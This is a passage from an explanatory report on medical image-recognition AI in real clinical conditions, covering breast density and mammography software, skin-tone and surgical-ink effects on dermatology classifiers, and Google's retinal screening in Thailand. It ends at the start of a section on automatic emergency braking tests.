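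The same software also scored each examination for cancer, and its accuracy fell as density rose. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* gives an area under the curve of 0.955 for the least dense breasts and 0.857 for the densest. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without.

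Nearly all of that fall came from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled examination. Their rate rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense breasts to 3.1 in the densest. When Larsen and colleagues counted only the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, density made no significant difference to the software. So the software had trouble mostly with cancers that radiologists had missed too. Some of these may have grown after the mammogram, in which case no reader could have found them.

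### A test with blurred mammograms

Software and radiologists may use different parts of a mammogram even when they find the same cancer. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* by blurring mammograms. They had ten radiologists judge whether each breast in 720 screening examinations contained cancer, and gave the same examinations to two neural network designs, each trained five times. One design zooms in on suspicious areas, as radiologists do, and the other processes several views of the breasts together.

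There were nine levels of blur, including none. The blur was a low-pass filter, which keeps a share of each spatial frequency f that depends on the filter's cutoff frequency f₀:

share kept = e^(−(f / f₀)² / 2)

With a cutoff of 1 cycle per millimetre, a pattern that repeats every half millimetre keeps about 14% of its strength, while one that repeats every centimetre keeps 99.5%. The eight levels of blur had cutoffs at wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 millimetres on the breast. Earlier research suggests that radiologists start to notice blur at about 0.4 millimetres.

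Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a random level of blur, because seeing it twice could have influenced the second answer. The networks processed every examination at every level. To compare the two, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which four numbers determine each answer:

chance of answering "cancer" = σ(lesion type + examination + blur + reader)

The function σ turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The blur term has a separate value for each type of lesion. The reader term accounts for each radiologist's habits, so one who often suspects cancer does not distort the estimate for blur. The researchers then calculated how well each side separated malignant breasts from the rest. For yes-or-no answers, they measured this as the share of malignant breasts called cancer minus the share of other breasts called cancer.

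The study covered two types of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks. Soft-tissue lesions include masses, asymmetries (dense areas in only one breast) and architectural distortions, where the tissue is pulled out of shape.

Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks perform worse on microcalcifications. The radiologists got worse with mild blurring and then levelled off, whereas the networks held steady at first and then kept getting worse under severe blurring. Both needed fine detail, so the results do not show whether they used different features.

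Blurring had almost no effect on how the radiologists judged soft-tissue lesions, but it made networks of both designs less confident and less accurate. The networks had been relying on fine detail that the radiologists did not need.

To find where that detail was, the researchers had seven radiologists draw boxes around the most suspicious areas in 120 of the examinations, up to three per view. The researchers then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole picture. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring the outside hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the inside hurt it much less. Area may explain part of this difference, because each box was about 250 pixels square, so three boxes cover fewer than 200,000 of a picture's several million pixels. Blurring random boxes of the same size would show how much the area matters.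 Still, the networks clearly used detail from places that the radiologists had not marked.

### What retraining changed

As with fog and car cameras, the networks could have failed because the blur removed information or because their training had included no blurred mammograms. To find out which, the researchers trained new networks on mammograms with the same blur as the test images.

For soft-tissue lesions, the retrained networks distinguished breasts with cancer from other breasts about as well on blurred images as the original networks did on sharp ones. The broad shapes contained enough information, so most of the original networks' drop in performance had come from the unfamiliar appearance of the blurred images. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only slightly, and the networks still did badly under severe blur, because enough blur erases specks a fraction of a millimetre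 wide and training cannot recover them.

The original networks therefore learned their dependence on fine detail from sharp images, much as networks trained on ImageNet learn a bias toward texture. This dependence would matter in a clinic if patients moved during the X-ray or a new machine produced slightly softer pictures.

### Why pooling hides the difference

Makino and colleagues also combined the two types of lesion, and the contrast between radiologists and networks vanished. This invented example, with 50 cancers of each type, shows how that can happen:

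| Reader and lesion | Found in sharp images | Found in blurred images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists, microcalcifications | 40 | 24 |
| Radiologists, soft tissue | 36 | 36 |
| Radiologists, all | 76 | 60 |
| Networks, microcalcifications | 40 | 32 |
| Networks, soft tissue | 36 | 28 |
| Networks, all | 76 | 60 |

Blur makes the radiologists and the networks miss 16 more cancers each, but the radiologists' 16 are all microcalcifications, while the networks miss 8 more of each type. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that blur affects both equally. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are merged. Subgroup analysis, which reports the groups separately, avoids it.

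The subgroups are also small. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts in the study were malignant, and the researchers counted 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions. Spread across nine levels of blur, the ten radiologists' readings of these lesions come to about 33 per level. With so few readings, the study could easily miss a fall of 10 percentage points in the share that radiologists found, so "almost no effect" is less precise than it sounds. The study also did not divide the breasts by density, so although it shows that radiologists and image-recognition systems use different detail, other studies have to show how dense tissue affects each.

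### False alarms in 3,183 examinations

Tara Shahrvini, Erika Wood and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compared false alarms by radiologists and by Transpara, a commercial program, on 3,183 digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT) examinations from 2013 to 2017. They defined a false alarm as a flagged examination with no breast cancer diagnosis within a year. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reports that the radiologists and Transpara both had false-alarm rates of just under 10%.

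The software and the radiologists raised false alarms at the same rate, but mostly for different women. Of 541 examinations with a false alarm, the software alone flagged 233, the radiologists alone flagged 237, and both flagged 71, or 13%. That overlap is larger than the 29 or so examinations expected if their errors were unrelated, but the error consistency (κ) comes to only about 0.15.

*What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) reports that the software and the radiologist marked the same spot in only 46 of the 71 cases, so the larger figure overstates their agreement. Eighteen of these 46 cases led to a biopsy, and eight of the biopsies found a high-risk lesion, which is not cancer but makes a later cancer more likely. A spot that both mark as suspicious may therefore deserve more attention, though eight lesions are too few to base a rule on.

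The false alarms also differed in kind:

| Feature | Software only | Radiologists only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings marked | 932 | 315 |
| Most common finding | Benign calcifications (40%) | Masses (47%) |
| Average age | 60 | 52 |
| Dense breasts | 24% | 57% |
| Earlier breast surgery | 37% | 11% |
| Earlier breast imaging | 95% | 78% |

The software marked about three spots for each examination it wrongly flagged, compared with about one for radiologists. Shahrvini and colleagues suggest that the software may be better at telling overlapping dense tissue from something suspicious. That would explain why radiologists alone raised about 135 false alarms in dense breasts and the software alone about 56.

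Age could also explain part of the gap. As women age, their breasts usually become less dense and harmless calcifications in the arteries become more common. Surgery also leaves scars and calcium deposits. Software that reacts strongly to calcifications will raise many of its false alarms in older women with fatty breasts, even if it is no better than a radiologist at reading dense tissue. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare women of the same age and surgical history.

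Radiologists could also consult earlier mammograms, which the software could not use. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* lists this as a possible reason for the software's higher recall rate in a larger UCLA study. A cluster of specks that has looked the same for six years is probably harmless, but it may look worrying in a single image.

Martiniussen and colleagues measured how much earlier mammograms affect radiologists' ratings. They took 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both scored in their highest 5%, although the women remained free of cancer for years. Two radiologists rated 93% of these examinations normal when they had earlier mammograms to compare. Without them, they rated only 58% of a similar set normal and most of the others "probably benign". Some of the gap between radiologists and software therefore comes from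 the information each has, not from how they process an image.

In these false alarms too, calcifications made up about 70% of what the models had marked. The most common finding among 120 cancers with equally high scores was a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from its edge, and none of the false alarms contained one. Developers might therefore be able to lower the scores for isolated calcifications without missing many cancers, but they would have to be careful, because calcifications were the only sign of 25% of the cancers.

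### Cancers that the software missed

Ok Hee Woo, Sung Eun Song and colleagues at Korea University studied the opposite error. They ran another commercial program, Lunit, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive breast cancers. It missed 154 of the cancers (14%), meaning it did not mark the correct place. Radiologists who reviewed the missed cancers in retrospect judged 95 visible enough to act on.

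Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* names overlapping dense tissue first among the reasons for these 95 misses. In Hall (2025), *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, the figures are 59% for dense breasts and 23% for places outside the usual mammary zone. Small size was another factor: 82% of the missed cancers measured 2 centimetres or less, compared with 61% of those the software found. (Hall's article once gives these percentages for tumours larger than 2 centimetres, but the researchers' own statement in the same article contradicts that.)

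The evidence that dense tissue causes missed cancers is weaker than it looks. If the 59% figure means that the woman had dense breasts, then dense breasts were less common among these misses than in the study as a whole, where more than 70% of women had them. If it means that reviewers blamed dense tissue for the miss, it reflects their opinion after the fact. Neither reading gives the separate miss rates for dense and fatty breasts, which a doctor would want to compare. The researchers' list of features that distinguished missed cancers from detected ones includes age, size, location and several traits of the tumour, but not density.

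The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, the most common type, whose growth depends on hormones, but only 9% of HER2-enriched cancers, which often contain microcalcifications. The same sensitivity to white specks that caused many false alarms at UCLA may have helped the program detect the HER2-enriched cancers. Calcium absorbs far more X-rays than glandular tissue does, so specks stand out in dense breasts where a soft mass may not.

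RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports that radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154 cancers the software missed. Together, the software and the radiologists therefore missed about 51 of the 1,097 cancers, or 5%, compared with 14% for the software alone.

The remaining 59 of the 154 resemble the sensor failures described in the first section, because radiologists saw nothing in the image to act on. But the images may still have contained signs of cancer. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* describes 40 cancers that software marked on mammograms but radiologists could not see. Of these, 39 were in dense breasts, including 28 in extremely dense ones.

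### What density does to each kind of error

One explanation could reconcile the UCLA and Korean results, in which most of the software's false alarms were in fatty breasts but reviewers blamed dense tissue for most of its avoidable misses. If software gives lower scores to everything in dense tissue, a fixed threshold will produce fewer false alarms and more misses there. Lowering the threshold for dense breasts would then solve much of the problem.

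Data from a single group of women count against this. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compares radiologists and software on the same examinations. The recall rate is the share of women called back for more tests, and sensitivity is the share of cancers found:

| Reader | Recall rate, non-dense | Recall rate, heterogeneously dense | Sensitivity, non-dense | Sensitivity, heterogeneously dense |
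| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 13.6% | 22.2% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Software | 4.0% | 6.5% | 77.8% | 63.6% |

In heterogeneously dense breasts, the software recalled a larger share of women and found a smaller share of cancers than in non-dense breasts. A shift in scores alone would have increased either unnecessary recalls or missed cancers, but not both. The recall rate rose by the same proportion, about 1.6 times, for the software and the radiologists, which suggests that density leads both to recall women unnecessarily. The sensitivity figure of 77.8% is less certain because there were few cancers, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. In extremely dense breasts, the software did better than the radiologists on every measure.

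The Norwegian review also points to more false alarms in dense tissue. Of the 120 high-scoring mammograms without cancer, 40% showed dense breasts, compared with 22% of the 120 with cancer. This is compatible with the UCLA result, because Martiniussen and colleagues compared the models' false alarms with their correct alarms, while Shahrvini and colleagues compared software's false alarms with radiologists' false alarms. Software can raise more false alarms in dense breasts than in fatty ones and still raise fewer in dense breasts than radiologists do.

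Small studies give conflicting results on whether software is more likely to miss cancers in dense breasts. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers one study in which six of the seven cancers that software missed were in dense breasts. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports eight missed cancers, none of them in dense breasts, although 15 of its 95 cancers were. The Norwegian figures from 200,000 examinations are the strongest evidence that software finds fewer cancers as density rises. They show the same trend for radiologists, whose interval cancers increased sixfold.

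Dense tissue makes misses more likely for both the software and human readers, and probably false alarms too. But most of the software's false alarms came from harmless calcifications that already had good contrast, so improving contrast would not prevent them. Comparison with the patient's earlier mammograms would probably help.

### What a second kind of reader is worth

Radiologists and software make different errors, so combining them can help, but the rule for combining them matters as much as it did for cameras and radar. In the UCLA data, recalling every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the software would have produced 541 false alarms among 3,183 examinations, or 17%. Recalling only women flagged by both would have reduced that to 71, or 2%, but would have missed every cancer that either one missed.

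The Swedish MASAI trial tested a compromise. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, software scored each examination first and sent those with low scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for them, and the radiologists decided whom to recall. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women, whom the researchers had assigned at random to this method or to ordinary double reading:

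| Result | With software | Double reading without software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, an earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

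ecancer also says that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which goes beyond the evidence. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's aim was to show that the new method was not much worse, with a limit of 20%, and it did that.

The table also shows where the gain in sensitivity came from. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. With software, screening missed 19.5% of cancers, or 1.55 per 1,000 women, so it must have found about 6.4. The same calculation gives about 5.0 for double reading. Screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only 0.2 interval cancers. The other extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when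 the cancers would have been larger, and a few might never have caused harm. Later rounds of screening would help to show how many there are of each.

Sensitivity was also higher with software in extremely dense breasts, at 71.1% compared with 60% without it, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). These figures are less certain than the overall ones because few women are in this category. Density still hides tumours from a radiologist with software, since 71.1% is well below the average of 80.5%.

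American results have been less favourable. In the larger UCLA study, Iris Chen and colleagues applied Transpara on its own to 26,693 conventional mammograms. Radiologists had recalled 7.2% of the women. According to Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, the software would have recalled 14% if it flagged only "elevated" risk and 41.8% if it also flagged "intermediate" risk. At the lower threshold it found 94% of the cancers, but no clinic could recall that many women. The study also reports that 99.8% of the women whom the software cleared at the higher threshold had no cancer, but even a program that cleared everyone would score 99.4% if 6 women in 1,000 have cancer.

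In another American study, Emily Ambinder and colleagues tested radiologists working with software at Johns Hopkins, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. They compared 21,630 examinations from before the introduction of the software, Transpara, with 24,520 from afterwards. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, reports that recalls went from 12.3% to 12.8% and cancers found from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000, neither a significant change. A gain as large as the 29% in MASAI would probably have shown up in a study of this size. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, and the software did not send the riskiest ones to a second radiologist.

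The radiologists at Johns Hopkins also seem to have made little use of the software's low scores. They recalled 8.5% of the women it rated low-risk, or about 1,280 women, who made up 41% of all recalls. Eight of the women rated low-risk had cancer. Automatically clearing everyone rated low-risk would have avoided most of those recalls but could have missed up to eight of the 171 cancers, which few doctors or patients would accept. If radiologists took a second look at each of these recalls with the low score in mind, they might avoid some of them at less risk.

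The benefit of pairing radiologists with software also depends on the radiologists continuing to search for themselves. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which radiologists coped well with the software's false marks but were at risk of searching less carefully when it marked nothing. If that happens often, radiologists will begin to miss the cancers that the software misses. Song advises colleagues to review the software's marks first and then re-examine dense areas and unusual locations. A clinic worried about this effect could instead have radiologists record their own findings before seeing the marks, though this would lose some of the time the software saves.

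## Skin and eye photographs taken in ordinary clinics

Doctors and nurses who photograph a mole or the back of an eye in an ordinary clinic have less control over the image than a breast-screening technician, who controls the exposure and the patient's position. The lighting, the camera and the objects in view vary from room to room, and each can change a recognition model's answer.

### Ink around a mole

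Before cutting out a suspicious mole, a doctor often marks the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved for medical use in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a lighted magnifier. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles both with and without ink, and also cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

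| Pictures | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | Specificity (harmless moles cleared) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% |

The ink raised the false-alarm rate from 15.9% to 54.2%, more than tripling it. People sometimes quote the increase as 40%, which is roughly right in percentage points (the exact figure is 38.3).

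The ink mainly raised all the scores. It changed their order much less, so the area under the curve fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. If every picture had ink, a higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms. But a real clinic sees both marked and unmarked moles, so no single threshold suits all of them.

The study suggests that the classifier had learned a shortcut, because doctors mark the moles that worry them and ink may therefore have been more common in the training pictures of melanomas. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 melanomas, 300 of them with ink, and 9,000 harmless moles, 180 of them with ink. Ink is then 15 times as common among the melanomas (30% against 2%). Each time training shifts the weights so that violet counts towards melanoma, the total error falls, because the change corrects more pictures than it spoils. The weight stops growing when ink counts for about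 as much as it is worth in the training set:

odds of melanoma with ink = odds from the mole's appearance × 15

If a mole's appearance gives it a 5% chance of being a melanoma, the odds are 5 to 95. Ink raises the odds to 75 to 95, a 44% chance. This inference is sound within the training set, where 300 of the 480 inked pictures show melanomas. It fails once someone draws on harmless moles too, just as the pneumonia model in the first section would fail at a hospital with different X-ray markers.

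The researchers also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected a score, which linked the false alarms to the blue marks. The maps do not show why the ink mattered. Some melanomas have blue-grey areas, so the network may have confused the ink with a real sign of disease. Repeating the test with green ink, or retraining the network without any inked pictures, would help test this explanation.

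Cropping out the markings produced fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked. Something else around the moles may have raised the scores, or the classifier may do better when the mole fills more of the picture.

### Skin tone in biopsied cases

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, found that ink and rulers in the picture made no difference to the accuracy of two skin classifiers, ModelDerm and HAM 10000. A third, DeepDerm, was slightly less accurate when they were present.

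Their main subject was skin tone. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, which staff had usually taken with a phone from about 15 centimetres away. A laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's reading of a picture. The researchers grouped the patients by Fitzpatrick type, a scale from I (very pale) to VI (very dark). They matched patients with types I–II to those with types V–VI by diagnosis, age, sex and date as closely as they could. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and their majority vote counted as one answer:

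| Observer | Area under the curve, light skin | Area under the curve, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% |

(The paper's text gives the dermatologists' last two figures as 72% and 59%, but its significance test fits the 84% and 40% in its table.)

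An area under the curve of 0.50 is no better than chance. The models had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 in earlier tests, so they did badly on these photographs even when the skin was light. HAM 10000 classified almost every lesion as harmless. Its developers had trained it only on dermoscopic images, and the threshold that suited those images was far too high for phone pictures.

Thresholds also explain part of the gap between skin tones. The dermatologists correctly classed 79% of the harmless lesions on dark skin as harmless, compared with 60% of those on light skin, and ModelDerm and DeepDerm also did so more often on dark skin. All three in effect applied a higher threshold for calling a lesion malignant on dark skin. Lowering that threshold would find more cancers but cause more false alarms, and it would not reverse the drop in area under the curve.

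Rare diseases account for some of that loss. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types, but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. When Daneshjou and colleagues excluded rare diseases, the dermatologists' area under the curve was 0.80 for light skin and 0.81 for dark, and ModelDerm's was 0.68 and 0.70. The gap remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62). Those two were trained mostly on images of white patients, whereas ModelDerm's training set also included Asian patients. Even among common cancers, the dermatologists found 39 of 42 on light skin and 10 of 16 on dark, though 16 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

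The researchers then continued training DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on part of the Stanford collection and tested them on the rest. DeepDerm's area under the curve rose to 0.72 for light skin and 0.74 for dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The photographs of dark skin therefore contained information that the original models had not used, as the blurred mammograms did for soft-tissue lesions. Three training methods that added no new images, but were meant to even out performance across image sources, did not close the gap between light and dark skin.

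On dark skin, both retrained models did better than the dermatologists. But the models had been trained on biopsied lesions from the same clinics, while the dermatologists had no such training and could not examine the patients or ask about their history. Each test also included only about ten cancers per skin group, although the researchers averaged the results over 20 random splits of the pictures. The improvement could be smaller at another hospital.

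### Follow-up studies of skin tone

Later work confirms the gap but does not settle its cause. A meta-analysis from December 2025, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an area under the curve 0.07 lower for darker skin, a smaller gap than the 0.09 to 0.15 for the three original models at Stanford. The meta-analysis also found that performance was best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphone pictures.

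There is little research to combine. In *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Dowie (2025) searched for papers from 2020 to 2025 and found only eight relevant to darker skin.

Multimodal models can have the same problem. SkinGPT-4 examines a picture of the skin and writes an assessment. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports gaps between the lightest and darkest skin of 0.10 in its diagnostic accuracy and 0.11 in how useful its answers were to a doctor. One dermatologist gave these scores, and another might have found different gaps. SkinGPT-4 is also a specialised system, so the results may not apply to the general multimodal models of 2026.

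Measuring skin tone is itself a weak point. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, points out that the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun, was not designed as a general scale of skin colour. Two people of the same Fitzpatrick type can have visibly different skin. Another 2026 review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, warns that published studies rarely make it possible to separate the effect of pigment from the effects of the diseases included, the part of the body and how the picture was taken.

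### Why a pixel does not show the colour of skin

Pigment and photography are hard to separate because a camera records only their combined effect. Before any correction, each of a pixel's three values depends on a product:

recorded value = light from the lamp × share the skin reflects

In this invented example, 1 is the brightest value the camera can record:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
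| Share that light skin reflects | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Light from a dim, warm lamp | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Recorded value | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Brown skin that reflects 36% of red, 21% of green and 13% of blue would produce a pixel with those three values under full white light. Skin of a different color could produce the same pixel under a different light, and neither a person nor a model could tell the two apart from that pixel alone.

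White balance is the camera's correction for the colour of the lamp. A grey card in the picture makes this easy. If the card reflects half of every colour but records as 0.30 red, 0.25 green and 0.20 blue under a warm lamp, scaling each channel until the card reads 0.50 also restores the skin's true values. Without a card, the camera has to estimate the lamp's colour. One simple method assumes that the whole picture should average out to grey. A close-up of skin is reddish throughout, so this method removes some of the skin's own colour, and a rash that fills the picture can lose its redness. Automatic exposure similarly pushes brightness towards a middle level, making pale skin darker and dark skin lighter. Modern cameras use more elaborate methods, but a picture that shows only skin gives those methods little information too.

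People partly discount the colour of the light, which is why white paper still looks white under a yellow lamp. The brain estimates the light from the whole scene, including walls, clothes and shadows. A doctor in the examination room can use all of these cues. If she sees only a cropped photograph on a screen, she loses most of them, and her position is closer to the model's.

Redness is also fainter on dark skin. A small share of the light, say 5%, reflects off the surface without reaching the blood vessels. Suppose light skin returns another 30% of the green light from deeper down, and inflammation reduces this to 20% because blood absorbs green. The total falls from 35% to 25%, a contrast of −0.29. If the pigment in dark skin absorbs five-sixths of the deeper light, the total falls from 10% to about 8.3%, a contrast of only −0.17. The surface reflection weakens the contrast as glare does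 in a car's camera. Many dermoscopes have a polarising filter that blocks much of this reflection.

Daneshjou and colleagues suggested that colour balance and the difficulty of photographing redness might explain the dermatologists' errors on dark skin, but tested neither. They found no significant difference in quality between the photographs of light and dark skin, and retraining closed the models' performance gap between the two without changing the photographs. For these models, too little training on dark skin was probably a bigger problem than poor photography.

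Developers can make a model less sensitive to lighting by randomly shifting the colours of its training pictures, as was done in the Stanford retraining. Shifting them too much could make the model worse, because colour helps to diagnose skin lesions. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour clearly reduced accuracy on skin images.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which can take up to ten weeks. Google's model was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give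 a result within ten minutes.

Some of the earlier evidence came from Thailand itself. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Google's researchers and Thai doctors tested such a model on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen to patients whose images were not.

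In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system in use by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade.

Room lighting was one reason. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* describes the national programme's cameras, which work without eyedrops to widen the pupil, so the pupil has to widen by itself in a dim room. A pupil 3 millimetres across has a quarter of the area of one 6 millimetres across, so less of the camera's flash gets in and less of the reflected light gets out, which leaves the picture dark or shadowed. Nurses often worked in poor lighting and photographed dozens of patients an hour,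 which left little time for each pupil to widen. Age matters too, since older people tend to have smaller pupils and more cataracts. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, people with ungradable images had an average age of 72.

Rejecting a fifth of images can affect more than a fifth of patients, because the programme takes one picture of each eye. The share of patients with at least one rejected picture would be 20% if both pictures always passed or failed together, and 36% if the results for the two eyes were independent. The true share probably lies between these figures.

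The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures so that the system would accept them. Most of the nurses told Beede and colleagues that they felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge its severity.

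The internet connection caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. Uploading two images per patient would account for 20 to 30 of those 120 minutes, so other delays must have taken up most of the time. Where the system worked well, it helped. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

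Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the system in Thai primary care clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. They report in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* that it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. As a precaution, retinal specialists also checked every image. Of the 7,651 patients analysed, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred, but this total includes people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with disease. An accurate system can therefore still lead to many extra appointments.

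Image quality has also been a problem in some American clinics. MDedge describes a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by trained photographers in specialty clinics.

### How strict should a quality gate be?

Google's system had a quality gate, which rejects poor images before the model grades them. The gate does the same job as degradation detection in a car, except that a nurse can usually take another picture. Without a gate, a classifier scores any image, as AlexNet did with pictures obscured by noise.

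To see what a gate costs, suppose that 1,000 patients come for screening and 100 of them have disease that needs treatment. In 800 patients the pictures are good, and the model finds 95% of the disease and clears 95% of the healthy. Another 120 have mediocre pictures, in which it finds 10 of the 12 cases and raises 8 false alarms. The last 80 have very poor pictures, in which it finds only 2 of the 8 cases and raises 10 false alarms. Assume that everyone whom the model flags for disease goes to the specialist, and that the specialist makes no mistakes:

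| Gate | Patients without a result | Patients sent to a specialist | Cases missed if all rejected patients go | Cases missed if half go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: rejects mediocre and very poor pictures | 200 | 312 | 4 | 14 |
| Moderate: rejects very poor pictures | 80 | 210 | 6 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 142 | 12 | 12 |

The strict gate is the safest if everyone with a rejected picture sees the specialist, but it misses more disease than having no gate if only half of them go. The model would have found 12 of the 20 cases among the mediocre and very poor pictures, so the strict gate finds more disease than no gate only when more than 60% of patients with rejected pictures see the specialist. Attendance depends on bus fares and working hours, so a laboratory test cannot measure it.

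A patient missed because the gate rejected her picture knows that nobody has checked her eyes and may come back later. Without a gate, eight of the twelve missed patients go home with an all-clear based on a picture too poor to support one.

In the Scottish study, 3,567 people had ungradable first images. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had ungradable images. The Thai nurses were therefore probably right about many of the eyes they judged healthy, but letting them ignore every rejection would mean missing some disease.

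A gate can also be stricter about all-clears than about findings of disease. Bleeding that shows clearly in one corner of a poor picture is enough reason for a referral, but an all-clear requires a good view of the whole area. If the system reported every finding of disease and withheld only the all-clears from mediocre and very poor pictures, 170 patients would leave without a result. If half of them then saw a specialist, the system would miss 8 cases, fewer than with any gate in the table. It would still send 312 people to a specialist, but the 12 with disease in poor pictures would know they had a reason to go.

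Better pictures would help with every kind of gate. If a darker room and a trained photographer cut the number of patients with poor pictures from 200 to 70, roughly the proportional difference between the American clinics, the strict gate would send about 130 fewer people away without a result. If half of the rejected patients attend, it would also miss about 8 cases instead of 14.

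## Testing vision systems for road vehicles

Carmakers and regulators have to find a vision system's weaknesses before the car goes on sale, because when a car on the road fails to detect a pedestrian, there is rarely time to correct the error.

### The American braking rule

In the United States, the main test will be Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, says that the brakes must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and the car must not touch the target at all. These are the pedestrian tests:

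| Dummy | Car's speed | Daylight | Dark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | yes | yes |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | yes | no |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | yes | no |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | yes | yes |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | yes | yes |

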